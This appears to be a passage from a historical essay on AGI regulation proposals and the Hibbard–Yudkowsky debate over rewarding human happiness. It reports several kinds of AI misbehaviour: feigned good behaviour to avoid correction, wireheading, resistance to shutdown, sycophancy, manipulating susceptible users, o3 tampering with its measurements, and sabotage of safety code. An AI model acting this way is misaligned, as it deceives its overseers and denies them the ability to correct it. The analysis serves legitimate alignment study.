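The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, requires the federal nanotechnology programme to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also orders a single study of responsible development that includes the use of nanotechnology in AI. This put superhuman AI in a federal statute in the same year as Hibbard's draft, but the act does not restrict anyone who builds it. The rejected amendment might have had more effect. Its 5 per cent share of the about $810 million authorised for 2005 would have been roughly $40 million, though most of that would probably have gone to more immediate problems such as toxic particles.

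Sherman told The Hill that computer scientists might never make a self-aware and ambitious computer, whereas genetic engineers start with material that is already both. In a later speech, he said he wanted society to be able to "pause and decide" whether to create "a new intelligent species or two". He was still warning his colleagues about a successor species in 2019.

### A judge's board and a sceptical panel

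Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a federal catastrophic risks assessment board in a 2004 book on catastrophic risks. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his proposal, the law would require scientists working in dangerous areas to submit their projects to the board, which would forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

To decide whether a risk was "undue," the board would have to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 6.4 billion people then alive, the expected toll would be 6,400 deaths, and a board might reasonably forbid it even though it would almost certainly do no harm. Physicists can at least attempt such an estimate for a particle accelerator, but nobody in 2004 could do so for an AGI project, so the decision would have depended mostly on who sat on the board. Posner did not think AGI was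 urgent and wrote that dedicated efforts could wait while people gathered more information.

In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, came to a similar view. It was sceptical overall about the risk from AGI but thought more research on the subject would be valuable. The *New York Times* covered the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which made it sound more alarmed than it was. Sotala and Yampolskiy took its conclusion as a sign that mainstream academics saw no serious threat and that regulation was therefore unlikely soon.

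They did not think this justified doing nothing. Scientists study how to deflect asteroids even though a fairly pessimistic estimate puts the chance of an impact capable of ending civilisation at about 0.1 per cent per century. The chance of AGI within a century seemed considerably higher. They also doubted that expertise in AI helps much with forecasting, because someone who predicts AGI decades ahead gets no quick feedback to learn from. This weakens confident predictions of early AGI as much as it weakens the panel's reassurance.

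The economist Robin Hanson suggested in the same year that society worry less about what machines value and more about whether they obey the law. If machines respect property rights and trade for what they want, people can keep their wealth and live on it, much as pensioners do. The survey objects that a cleverer trader can ruin someone without stealing anything. It also cites Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

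### Machines as treaty inspectors

In papers from 2009 and 2010, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, suggested that intelligent machines could inspect laboratories for treaty violations. This offered a way round the refusal to admit inspectors that had troubled Hughes, because a machine could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but be able to report only whether the treaty had been breached. In the simplest version, it might send one message a month, either "compliant" or "violation". At one bit per message, it would reveal at most 12 bits a year, too little to describe a weapon.

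It is hard to get both sides to trust the machine. The country under inspection has to be sure that it has no hidden way to send more, and the other country has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to answer "compliant". A bare report of a violation is easy to deny, but one with evidence reveals more secrets. A machine that can recognise a secret AGI project may itself need to be quite advanced, so the treaty depends on somebody having already built a trustworthy machine of that kind.

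Shulman also thought that early AI could look for secret projects in the data from mass surveillance and wiretapping. He expected such tools to help create a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level of world order. Goertzel later proposed that an AI nanny carry out the surveillance.

It was uncertain whether states would agree to any of this. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued that AGI would be so destabilising that leaders might cooperate more than usual. Mark Gubrud had argued in 1997 that advanced automation would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. Such self-reliance would also weaken the sanctions in Hughes's plan, because a country whose machines make everything it needs loses little when others stop trading with it.

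### Paying for a safe machine

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that computing power was so central to military strength that nobody could regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". He also thought it would be very hard to stop individuals from doing the research, even within one country.

He wanted the United States to fund Friendly AI instead. He took the term from the Singularity Institute but defined it more weakly, as an AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom "through either malevolence or stupidity". He argued that public money would draw researchers in the most technologically advanced country towards safe designs, and that a Friendly AI might then help prevent less friendly ones.

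McGinnis's second reason was that he expected new technologies to arrive faster than governments could assess them, a concern that had little to do with dangerous AI. Hardly anyone foresaw global warming when energy-intensive machines first spread, and he thought later surprises would leave less time to respond. In his view, AI could act as a "fire alarm" by finding consequences that people had missed, and could also calm unjustified fears that would otherwise hold back useful inventions.

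McGinnis considered the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown because it assumed that AI would share human malevolence. This does not address Yudkowsky's fear of accidents, although McGinnis's definition does allow for stupidity. The larger problem is that a grant to one project does not stop another. Sotala and Yampolskiy require a plan to ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe or unable to do considerable harm. McGinnis's plan meets this requirement only if the Friendly AI comes first and can restrain the others.

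An agency that pays for Friendly AI also has to recognise it, and Yudkowsky doubted that officials could make much the same judgement. Shane Legg, later a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a funding body that would work like a venture capital firm, backing promising teams and dropping any that made no significant progress on safe AGI. This would correct some bad choices if the funders could tell progress on safety from progress on capability.

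Bostrom had called the general strategy "differential technological progress", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It is often unclear whether a technology is dangerous or protective. For example, better communication networks would give a hostile AGI more machines to break into, but they might also be more resilient.

### Review boards for AGI research

In 2011, William Daley called for a government panel on AGI issues. In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy, who later coauthored the survey, and Joshua Fox made the more specific proposal that review boards examine research that might lead to AGI. These would resemble the institutional review boards that oversee medical and social research on people at universities. A board that found such research could supervise it, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it, while encouraging work on safety.

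University review boards are attractive because academics are used to them and because approval comes before the work starts, as it must in a hard takeoff. But Yudkowsky's objections to review boards apply here too, and university boards would have little power over private companies, where Hibbard expected the most dangerous machines to appear.

### Goertzel and Pitt's case for openness

Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in 2012 that nobody could define AGI well enough to regulate it. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt saw no clear division between AGI and narrow AI (programs for particular tasks) and pointed out that attempts to draw one had failed. A program might begin by translating contracts, then answer questions about them, and later negotiate them, with no obvious point at which it becomes an AGI. Because such programs would also be profitable in many industries, Goertzel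 and Pitt thought governments were unlikely to restrict them over speculative long-term risks.

The point about profit is stronger than the one about definitions. Like a speed limit, a law could use a crude but measurable quantity, such as Hibbard's operations per second, instead of defining intelligence.

Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and politicians, as the Soviet satellite did for spaceflight in 1957. They thought it might be too late by then, because full human-level AGI could follow fairly soon, while new arms control treaties would take considerably longer to negotiate.

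After the launch of the real Sputnik, Congress passed the law that created NASA within ten months, but the Outer Space Treaty took more than nine years. This suggests that timing is mainly a problem for treaties, and that a national agency might be in place in time.

Goertzel and Pitt preferred to develop AGI as open-source software, which anyone can read, change and run. They wanted to start while computers and programming tools were still primitive, so that progress would be slow and gradual. In 2008, Hibbard had also recommended open-source AI, but as an addition to regulation.

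Openness would let outsiders find faults and would make it harder for one company or army to keep AGI to itself. But it would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. On its own, the proposal therefore does not meet the requirement that nearly all AGIs be safe. Goertzel and Pitt discussed a partial answer, a network of AGIs that would police other AGIs and stop any of them from suddenly gaining too much power. The advantage of primitive computers is also temporary, and starting early may shorten it by attracting more people and money to the field.

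### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Trigger | Who enforces it | Reach | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Signs of dangerous technology | Transnational agencies | Worldwide | Economic sanctions, up to military force |
| Posner | A project in a dangerous area | Federal board | United States | The board forbids the project |
| Shulman | Evidence of a treaty breach | States, with machine inspectors | Countries in the treaty | The inspectors report the breach |
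| McGinnis | None | A government funder | United States | Nothing, beyond getting no grant |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | Research that a board links to AGI | Review boards | Research institutions | Supervision, funding limits or a ban |
| Goertzel and Pitt | None | Perhaps a network of AGIs | Worldwide | The network limits the machine's power |

The boards could stop a project, but only within one country or institution. The worldwide plans depended either on governments that had previously refused similar inspections or on machines that did not yet exist. Unlike with Hibbard's trigger, a researcher could not determine in advance whether the triggers in these proposals covered a particular project.

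Soon after this period, Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that combined several of these features. A body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another line of research. If there was, member states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight of researchers and some oversight of scientific publications. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this possibly the most detailed proposal so far. They said Hibbard's proposal lacked detail, but they relied on his 2005 paper and did not cite the 2003 draft, which specified the machines to be controlled more precisely than Wilson's plan did.

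### The survey's verdict on regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation", though they thought the most effective approach remained unclear. They listed regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term, mainly because they thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They also noted that many technologies had been successfully regulated at the international level.

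They reached this view despite many difficulties. A single country that refuses to cooperate might cause a catastrophe, and limits on research in one place may encourage researchers elsewhere to hurry. The economist James Miller suggested that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. Companies have a similar incentive to take risks, since each can reason that a competitor will take them anyway. Industries with money at stake will lobby over any law, and developers who think the danger is exaggerated may follow the law's wording but not its purpose.

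The authors considered mass surveillance ethically troubling and doubted that voters would accept it because of AGI alone. They were also unsure it would be necessary, because advanced research usually needs large investments, which governments might notice without watching everyone.

The successful precedents are weaker support than they seem, because Hughes had reviewed the record for nuclear and biological weapons and found only slight progress. The arms race argument is stronger, but it supports only rules that the main competitors share. By the survey's own reasoning, a strict law in one country could make the race worse, so a national board like Posner's would need either an accompanying treaty or a national lead large enough for the country to slow down without being overtaken.

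## The dispute over happiness as a reward, 2004–2014

Yudkowsky had argued since 2003 that human happiness is an unsafe thing to reward. If he was right, even perfect enforcement of Hibbard's rule would end in disaster. In June 2006 he asked several mailing lists to comment on a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out in 2008. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs as written but does not do what its programmers expected.

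In an email that Hibbard later posted online, Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes. He had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote real people, and Hibbard had made the mistake in a peer-reviewed journal rather than in conversation. Hibbard defended versions of the idea until 2012, when he admitted an error in it, though not the one Yudkowsky had made famous.

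### The smiley faces and the tanks

Hibbard's recogniser would learn from examples what happiness looks like. Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence that got its reward from the network might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", because it could make vastly more of them than of happy people. The designers would get no warning, because while the machine was too weak to build such things, it could get smiles only by pleasing people and would seem to work.

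Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, where one commenter suggested that a weak machine's good behaviour might be deliberate. The few smiles it can earn honestly are worth almost nothing next to those it could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well would then be to stop its programmers from correcting it.

Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show how a network can learn the wrong thing. Researchers wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks, so they took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted all the others correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photos, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

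Yudkowsky wrote that he had heard several versions of the story, had never found an original source, and did not know whether it was true. His argument does not depend on the story being true. A test can show that a network correctly classifies more examples of the same kind, but it can't guarantee that the network will do so in a different setting, and a superintelligence would create settings that nobody had photographed.

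The difficulty is that a set of examples never picks out a single rule. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶, or 64, of those ways still fit all the labels. With pictures of a realistic size, trainers can label only a minute fraction of the possible pictures. The network learns one of the remaining rules, depending on how it generalises, and its designers may not find out which until it encounters something new.

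### Telling things apart and sorting them

Hibbard replied to the draft within days. He said that he had never proposed a network like the army's, that he had replaced the 2001 design in 2004, and that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He concluded that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason.

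Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, since even a simple program can do so by comparing the pictures pixel by pixel. But the machine also has to sort them into smiles and non-smiles, and the pictures alone don't determine what counts as a smile. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the army's photos in the same way, would still sort them by the weather. The machine is its code, and he thought Hibbard was instead imagining something separate that could read the code and reject it if it looked wrong.

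A machine that works out what its designers meant has therefore learned a fact about them, which need not change its goals. Similarly, people may know that a taste for sugar evolved because it led their ancestors to ripe fruit, but knowing this doesn't make artificial sweeteners taste worse to them.

Hibbard gave a better answer on 15 June, writing that people agree closely on what counts as a human being and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to sort things as they do. This put human judgement into the reward, so he no longer relied on intelligence to supply it. He also accepted Yudkowsky's wording, that the machine should classify as humans do, in place of his own phrase about recognising people accurately.

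The consensus is weakest in the cases that worried Yudkowsky. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Nobody could learn how to judge her case from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, where no one was on life support. Hibbard conceded that some cases were ambiguous, but a superintelligence could create a great many such cases.

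Hibbard and Yudkowsky also used "reinforcement learning" differently. For Hibbard it covered almost anything that learns from success, including evolution and the scientific method, so he thought an objection to one algorithm did not refute his proposal. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can promise a different algorithm without the problem, and that Hibbard had not produced one.

Image recognition has since supported both of them in part. Networks did become good at telling drawings from people, as Hibbard expected. But in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started with random pictures, repeatedly altered them, and kept the ones a leading image network scored highest. Many looked like static or wallpaper to people, but the network was more than 99 per cent confident that they showed familiar objects. Searching for the highest score exposes mistakes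 that ordinary photographs would not, and a machine rewarded by a recogniser has an incentive to search in this way.

### Loosemore's defence

Loosemore (2014) defended Hibbard's complaint about the stupid superintelligence in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to a scenario in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and that it is therefore odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

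Loosemore argued that such a machine would know its knowledge was uncertain, its reasoning could go wrong and its designers made mistakes. If the programmers protested that they had meant something else, the machine could carry on only by dismissing strong evidence that it was malfunctioning. He called the assumption that it would do so the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expected a real machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

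However, the machine's fallibility concerns its beliefs. Evidence can correct a machine that wrongly believes a bridge is safe. But a machine rewarded for smiles is correct when it predicts that the drip will produce them. The programmers' protest is evidence that they built the machine badly, but this affects what the machine does only if its goal already refers to what they intended.

Loosemore's stronger argument was for a separate part of the program that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. In 2011, Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore answered that a machine required to ask before it acts must also ask before it rewires anyone. This works if asking is a strict condition and not just another way to earn reward,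 though a clever machine could still win approval by describing its plan misleadingly.

He also thought the scenarios applied only to machines with one explicit goal and rigid logic. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints shape each decision, and noted that about seven billion human brains already worked this way. Some people are cruel, so the design does not guarantee kindness, but few people sacrifice everything else to a single aim.

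### What Hibbard changed

By the time Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. His short 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, proposed two interacting learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it recognises agree with it. The other learns to act, and is rewarded when those people are happy. Because the first process never stops learning, it can keep up as technology changes what people are like. Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on the 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that.

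The 2004 design would let people correct many ordinary errors, such as the machine mistaking a polite smile for joy. But the machine would take corrections from whoever it currently recognised as human, and it may be wrong about who is human. If it built 80 billion talking dolls and accepted them as people, they would outvote the eight billion real people by ten to one. Yudkowsky predicted a similar failure, in which a horde of things that resemble programmers say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

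Hibbard's 2005 paper addressed a different objection, that the machine would drug everyone. He wanted it to value lasting well-being over immediate pleasure, and cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's observation that people who chase pleasure rarely find happiness, while people with a purpose often do. To do this, the machine would give future happiness nearly as much weight as present happiness. Suppose a drug adds ten points of happiness today and takes away two points on each of the next 20 days. A machine that counts each day half as much as the one before values the drug at about 10 − 2 = 8 and hands it out. If it counts each day 99 per cent as much, the value is about 10 − 36 = −26, and it withholds the drug.

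This deals with drugs that wear off and leave people miserable, but not with a permanent change to the brain. In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognise the result as long-term life satisfaction. He said that satisfied people are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation, and that the machine would share this understanding. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is a large part of how they express their emotions.

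Hibbard's answer rules out the crudest kind of alteration, but it still allows the machine to make people easier to satisfy while they go on working, talking and falling in love. If a man longs to be a concert pianist, the machine can spend ten years teaching him, or it can make him want to be something easier to become. He may sincerely report a satisfying life either way.

Hibbard (2008) made the last revision in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*. Any mind that wanted intelligence well above the human level would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of "all other intelligent minds". Extending the duty from humans to all minds creates another problem, because a machine can manufacture minds that are easy to satisfy. In 2006 Hibbard had suggested averaging people's happiness so that the machine would gain nothing from merely increasing their number, but averaging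 does not solve this problem. If eight billion people have a satisfaction of 6 out of 10 and the machine adds 72 billion simple minds at 10, the average rises to (8 × 6 + 72 × 10) ÷ 80 = 9.6, although none of the original eight billion people is better off.

### Three failures

Much of the confusion came from treating three different failures as one. The machine may have a faulty classifier that mistakes dolls or drawings for happy people. It may tamper with the reward signal so that it no longer depends on the classifier. Or it may change people so that they really are satisfied, by the classifier's standard, with far less effort.

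A toy example compares these with helping people. A town has 1,000 inhabitants, each with a satisfaction of 5 out of 10, and the machine's reward is the total of the scores it detects. The machine can improve everyone's life enough to raise their satisfaction to 7, build a million smiling dolls that a faulty classifier scores at 10 each, overwrite its reward with one billion, or alter the inhabitants' brains so that they all reach 10.

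| Action | Reward with a faulty classifier | Reward with a perfect classifier | Reward with a perfect classifier and a tamper-proof signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve lives | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Build dolls | 10,005,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Overwrite the signal | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Alter people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the first design, improving lives scores lowest of the four options. Fixing the classifier makes the dolls worthless, and protecting the signal makes tampering worthless, but altering people still scores 10,000 against 7,000 for helping them. If the machine could eventually bring everyone to 10 by improving their lives, the two totals would be equal, and it would probably choose the quicker method. A weak machine that can only improve lives will do so under all three designs, so testing it would not reveal these problems.

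Hibbard's reply about telling faces from pictures addresses only the dolls. Yudkowsky had also written in *Magical Categories* that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would, once powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

### The formal version

Around 2011 several researchers restated these worries mathematically. An ideal reinforcement learner chooses the actions that maximise E[Σ rₜ], the expected sum of the rewards it will receive, where rₜ is the reward at time t. The formula includes only a number that the machine receives, not people or their happiness, so designers have to hope that the number stays connected to what they care about.

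In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such a learner does if it can break the connection. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and added a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that changes the agent's next observation, including its reward.

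In their argument, p is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, 1 is the highest reward per step, and r is the average reward the agent expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), because the agent might earn the full reward if there is no box. So the box is the better choice once p exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r), which is about 83 per cent if r is 0.8 and about 67 per cent if r is 0.5. An agent that explores can become confident enough that the box exists to pass this threshold.

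Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about two other kinds of agent. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will fake them, and an agent that tries to predict its observations correctly will make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the delusion box, since it learns nothing from observations it has faked. This does not make it safe, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to consider how its experiments affect people.

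Ring and Orseau found that a machine with its reward stuck at the maximum would not necessarily be harmless. They let the environment change the agent's code and gave a reinforcement learner a delusion box, which it could use to keep its reward at the maximum. In the special case they analysed, the learner's best strategy is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already has all the reward it can get and can only lose it, so anyone who might switch it off is a threat.

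Muehlhauser and Helm reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), that a pure reward maximiser might never become superintelligent because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Ring and Orseau's agent can do this because they assumed unlimited computing power and let it work with its own code. Real systems do not have unlimited computing power, but they can increasingly work with their own code.

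### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed dropping the reward. His "value learner" has a list of possible utility functions, which are rules that score how well things have gone, and uses the evidence to estimate the probability that each is the right one. It then chooses the action with the highest expected score across the list, E[Σ P(U | h) × U(h)], where U is a possible utility function, h is everything the machine has done and observed, and the sum runs over the list.

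For example, a household robot may assign a 60 per cent probability to a widow wanting company and 40 per cent to her wanting to be left alone. If a visit is worth 10 points in the first case and −20 in the second, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot stays away until it has more information. It gains nothing by forcing her to smile, provided it doesn't count a forced smile as evidence of what she wants.

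Dewey's machine works only if its designers can tell it what counts as evidence. If they get this wrong, the machine may steer the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when a machine has no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. He found a full solution for machines that assign probabilities to utility functions, as Dewey's does, but noted that nobody yet knew how to build a general agent with the features the solution requires.

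In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) kept a fixed goal but changed what it refers to. He gave the example of his dogs, which were out of sight but which he believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared about their actual condition, not what he could see at that moment. He wanted a machine to work the same way, first learning a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computing its utility from the state of the model. Where the machine is unsure of the true state, it averages over the possibilities: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), where q is the model and z is a possible history of the world's hidden state.

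In one of his two examples, a machine can directly observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The machine earns 1 point each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is certain about three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. It can also feed itself false observations, but then it loses track of the switch and its model predicts an average of 0.5. It keeps watching because the points depend on the switch's actual position, not on what the machine sees.

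Hibbard also proved that, under certain assumptions, such a machine would not rewrite its utility function, because it would judge the change by its present values and find no benefit. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard compared this to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He cared about his wife and his health, and he could foresee that he would stop caring about them if he became an addict.

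He acknowledged that he had two worked examples but no general proof that machines of this kind avoid deluding themselves. In a world without chance, a machine that has learned everything no longer needs to observe the world, so nothing discourages it from blocking its own observations. The designers must also describe what they value before the machine has built its model, and a description such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in the model or the wrong thing. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) added that every learned model is approximate, so the utility computed from it only approximates what the designers intended.

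*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that basing utility on the state of the world does not necessarily prevent wireheading either. If that state includes the machine's reward reading, even after the machine has altered it, and the utility function values a high reading, the machine will alter the reading. Hibbard told its authors privately that his utility functions were different in spirit, but they thought a similar argument against wireheading seemed to apply to both kinds. Designers still have to define utility in terms of people rather than a measurement of them.

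### Whether a machine can learn human values

In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's 2012 dialogue, Hibbard's optimism rested partly on an analogy with language. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned patterns from large amounts of real text worked better. He thought people could not write down their values or their grammar, and that a machine would have to learn both from examples. This view has held up very well, since language models trained on text can now describe what most people would want in a wide range of situations.

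Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew what the machine should be learning. He asked whether "human" includes people with severe brain injuries or people who have greatly enhanced their own minds. He also asked whether "values" are what the brain's reward system encodes or what people would endorse after careful reflection. He compared building a first superintelligence that learned human values and acted on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

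Hibbard accepted that no perfect solution existed but thought that many imperfect ones would be good enough. He argued that every reasonable person considers human extinction about the worst thing that could happen, so any sensible way of combining people's values should rule it out. Muehlhauser answered that some philosophers would accept a painless extinction to end suffering, and that a machine could avoid extinction by keeping people in zoos or lobotomising them. The second point is much stronger, because a few philosophers would barely affect the combined result. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and said he would publish one if he had it.

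During the exchange he listed several obstacles to turning human values into a utility function. One was that people's preferences change with their experiences, and he remarked that "propaganda works". A machine rewarded for satisfying preferences could exploit this by changing what people prefer.

### The error Hibbard admitted

In September 2012, two months after the dialogue ended, Hibbard acknowledged the mistake in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications. The machine would maximise its reward "by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had identified in 2005 and Dewey in 2011.

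Hibbard did not concede that the machine would mistake smiley faces for people. He still considered that claim wrong, and now also moot. The distinction is fair, since misclassifying people and changing the people being classified are different failures. But he gave incomplete credit. In 2006 Powell had already described the error Hibbard now admitted, and Yudkowsky had described it in 2008 with his example of permanent smiles. Hibbard had answered them as if they doubted that the machine could recognise satisfaction.

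His model-based utility functions do not remove this error by themselves. If the machine values John Smith's satisfaction and alters him so that he is easily satisfied, its model will correctly show that he is satisfied. One remedy is to judge every possible future by the values people hold now, before the machine can change them. Few people want a machine to rewire them, so a plan to do that would score badly. The drawback is that the machine would keep to today's values even where people would later have good reasons to change them, as they did with their views on slavery.

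### Machines trained on approval

AI companies now train chatbots partly on human approval, using a method similar to Hibbard's 2001 design. People compare or rate answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens when this optimisation is taken further. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell, which is a mild version of the smiley-face problem.

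OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that the company began to withdraw it after three days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The ratings reflected users' approval of single answers, which is the immediate pleasure that Hibbard warned against in 2005.

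Approval can also go up while people get worse advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else, so a test of average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

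Reward hacking occurs when a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model did this in programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, the model found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the measurement of the program's running time. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's expectation that a machine which understands its designers' intentions will correct itself, and it supports Muehlhauser's remark about capability and motivation.

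Unlike these systems, the ideal agent in the formal argument calculates its future reward before every action. A chatbot gets reward during training, when the reward adjusts its network, and usually gets none when it talks to a customer. It keeps habits that earned reward in training, which may or may not include pursuing reward for its own sake. It also cannot rebuild anyone's brain. Yudkowsky's argument concerned a machine that nobody could withdraw, whereas a company can withdraw a chatbot, as OpenAI did within days.

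An experiment at Anthropic shows another difference. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine how the model behaved. A law that specified only the reward, as Hibbard's draft did, would leave much of a modern system's character unregulated.

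## The AI nanny and the machine guardians before it, 2001–2012

Hibbard expected people to enforce his rule until safe superintelligent machines could take over. Other writers proposed that a machine do the policing from the start, though they disagreed about how intelligent it should be and how long it should stay in charge. In 2011, Goertzel proposed the AI nanny, a mildly superhuman machine that would watch the whole world, hold back dangerous technology and give up power within 200 years.

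### Yudkowsky's Sysop

In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that would act as the operating system of the solar system. He called it a Sysop, short for system operator. An operating system lets each program use its own memory freely but stops it from overwriting another's, and the Sysop would apply similar rules to matter. People could do anything with material they owned, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error.

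Yudkowsky was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in "polises", communities that run on computers a few metres across. The polises are at peace because everyone is free, rich and immortal. Yudkowsky saw two dangers in such a world.

The first was a single aggressor. If many AIs each set up a community, one of them will eventually attack the others. If each AI has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent among 100 AIs and over 99 per cent among 500. The aggressor would absorb everyone not already protected by another superintelligence.

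The second danger was a "hell polis", whose rulers create and torture trillions of victims. Nobody can rescue the victims if the defences are strong enough to stop every attack. Better defences therefore reduce the first danger but make the second worse, which is why Yudkowsky wanted one authority underneath all the communities.

He wanted the AI to make this decision, not its programmers. They would build a Friendly AI, which would become the Sysop only if it agreed that the dangers were real and that a single authority would help. It would then offer each of the six billion people alive a choice between staying on Earth and moving into a computer with an equal share of the solar system. The plan assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of Friendly AI. The Sysop would rule after the singularity and let people become as intelligent as they liked.

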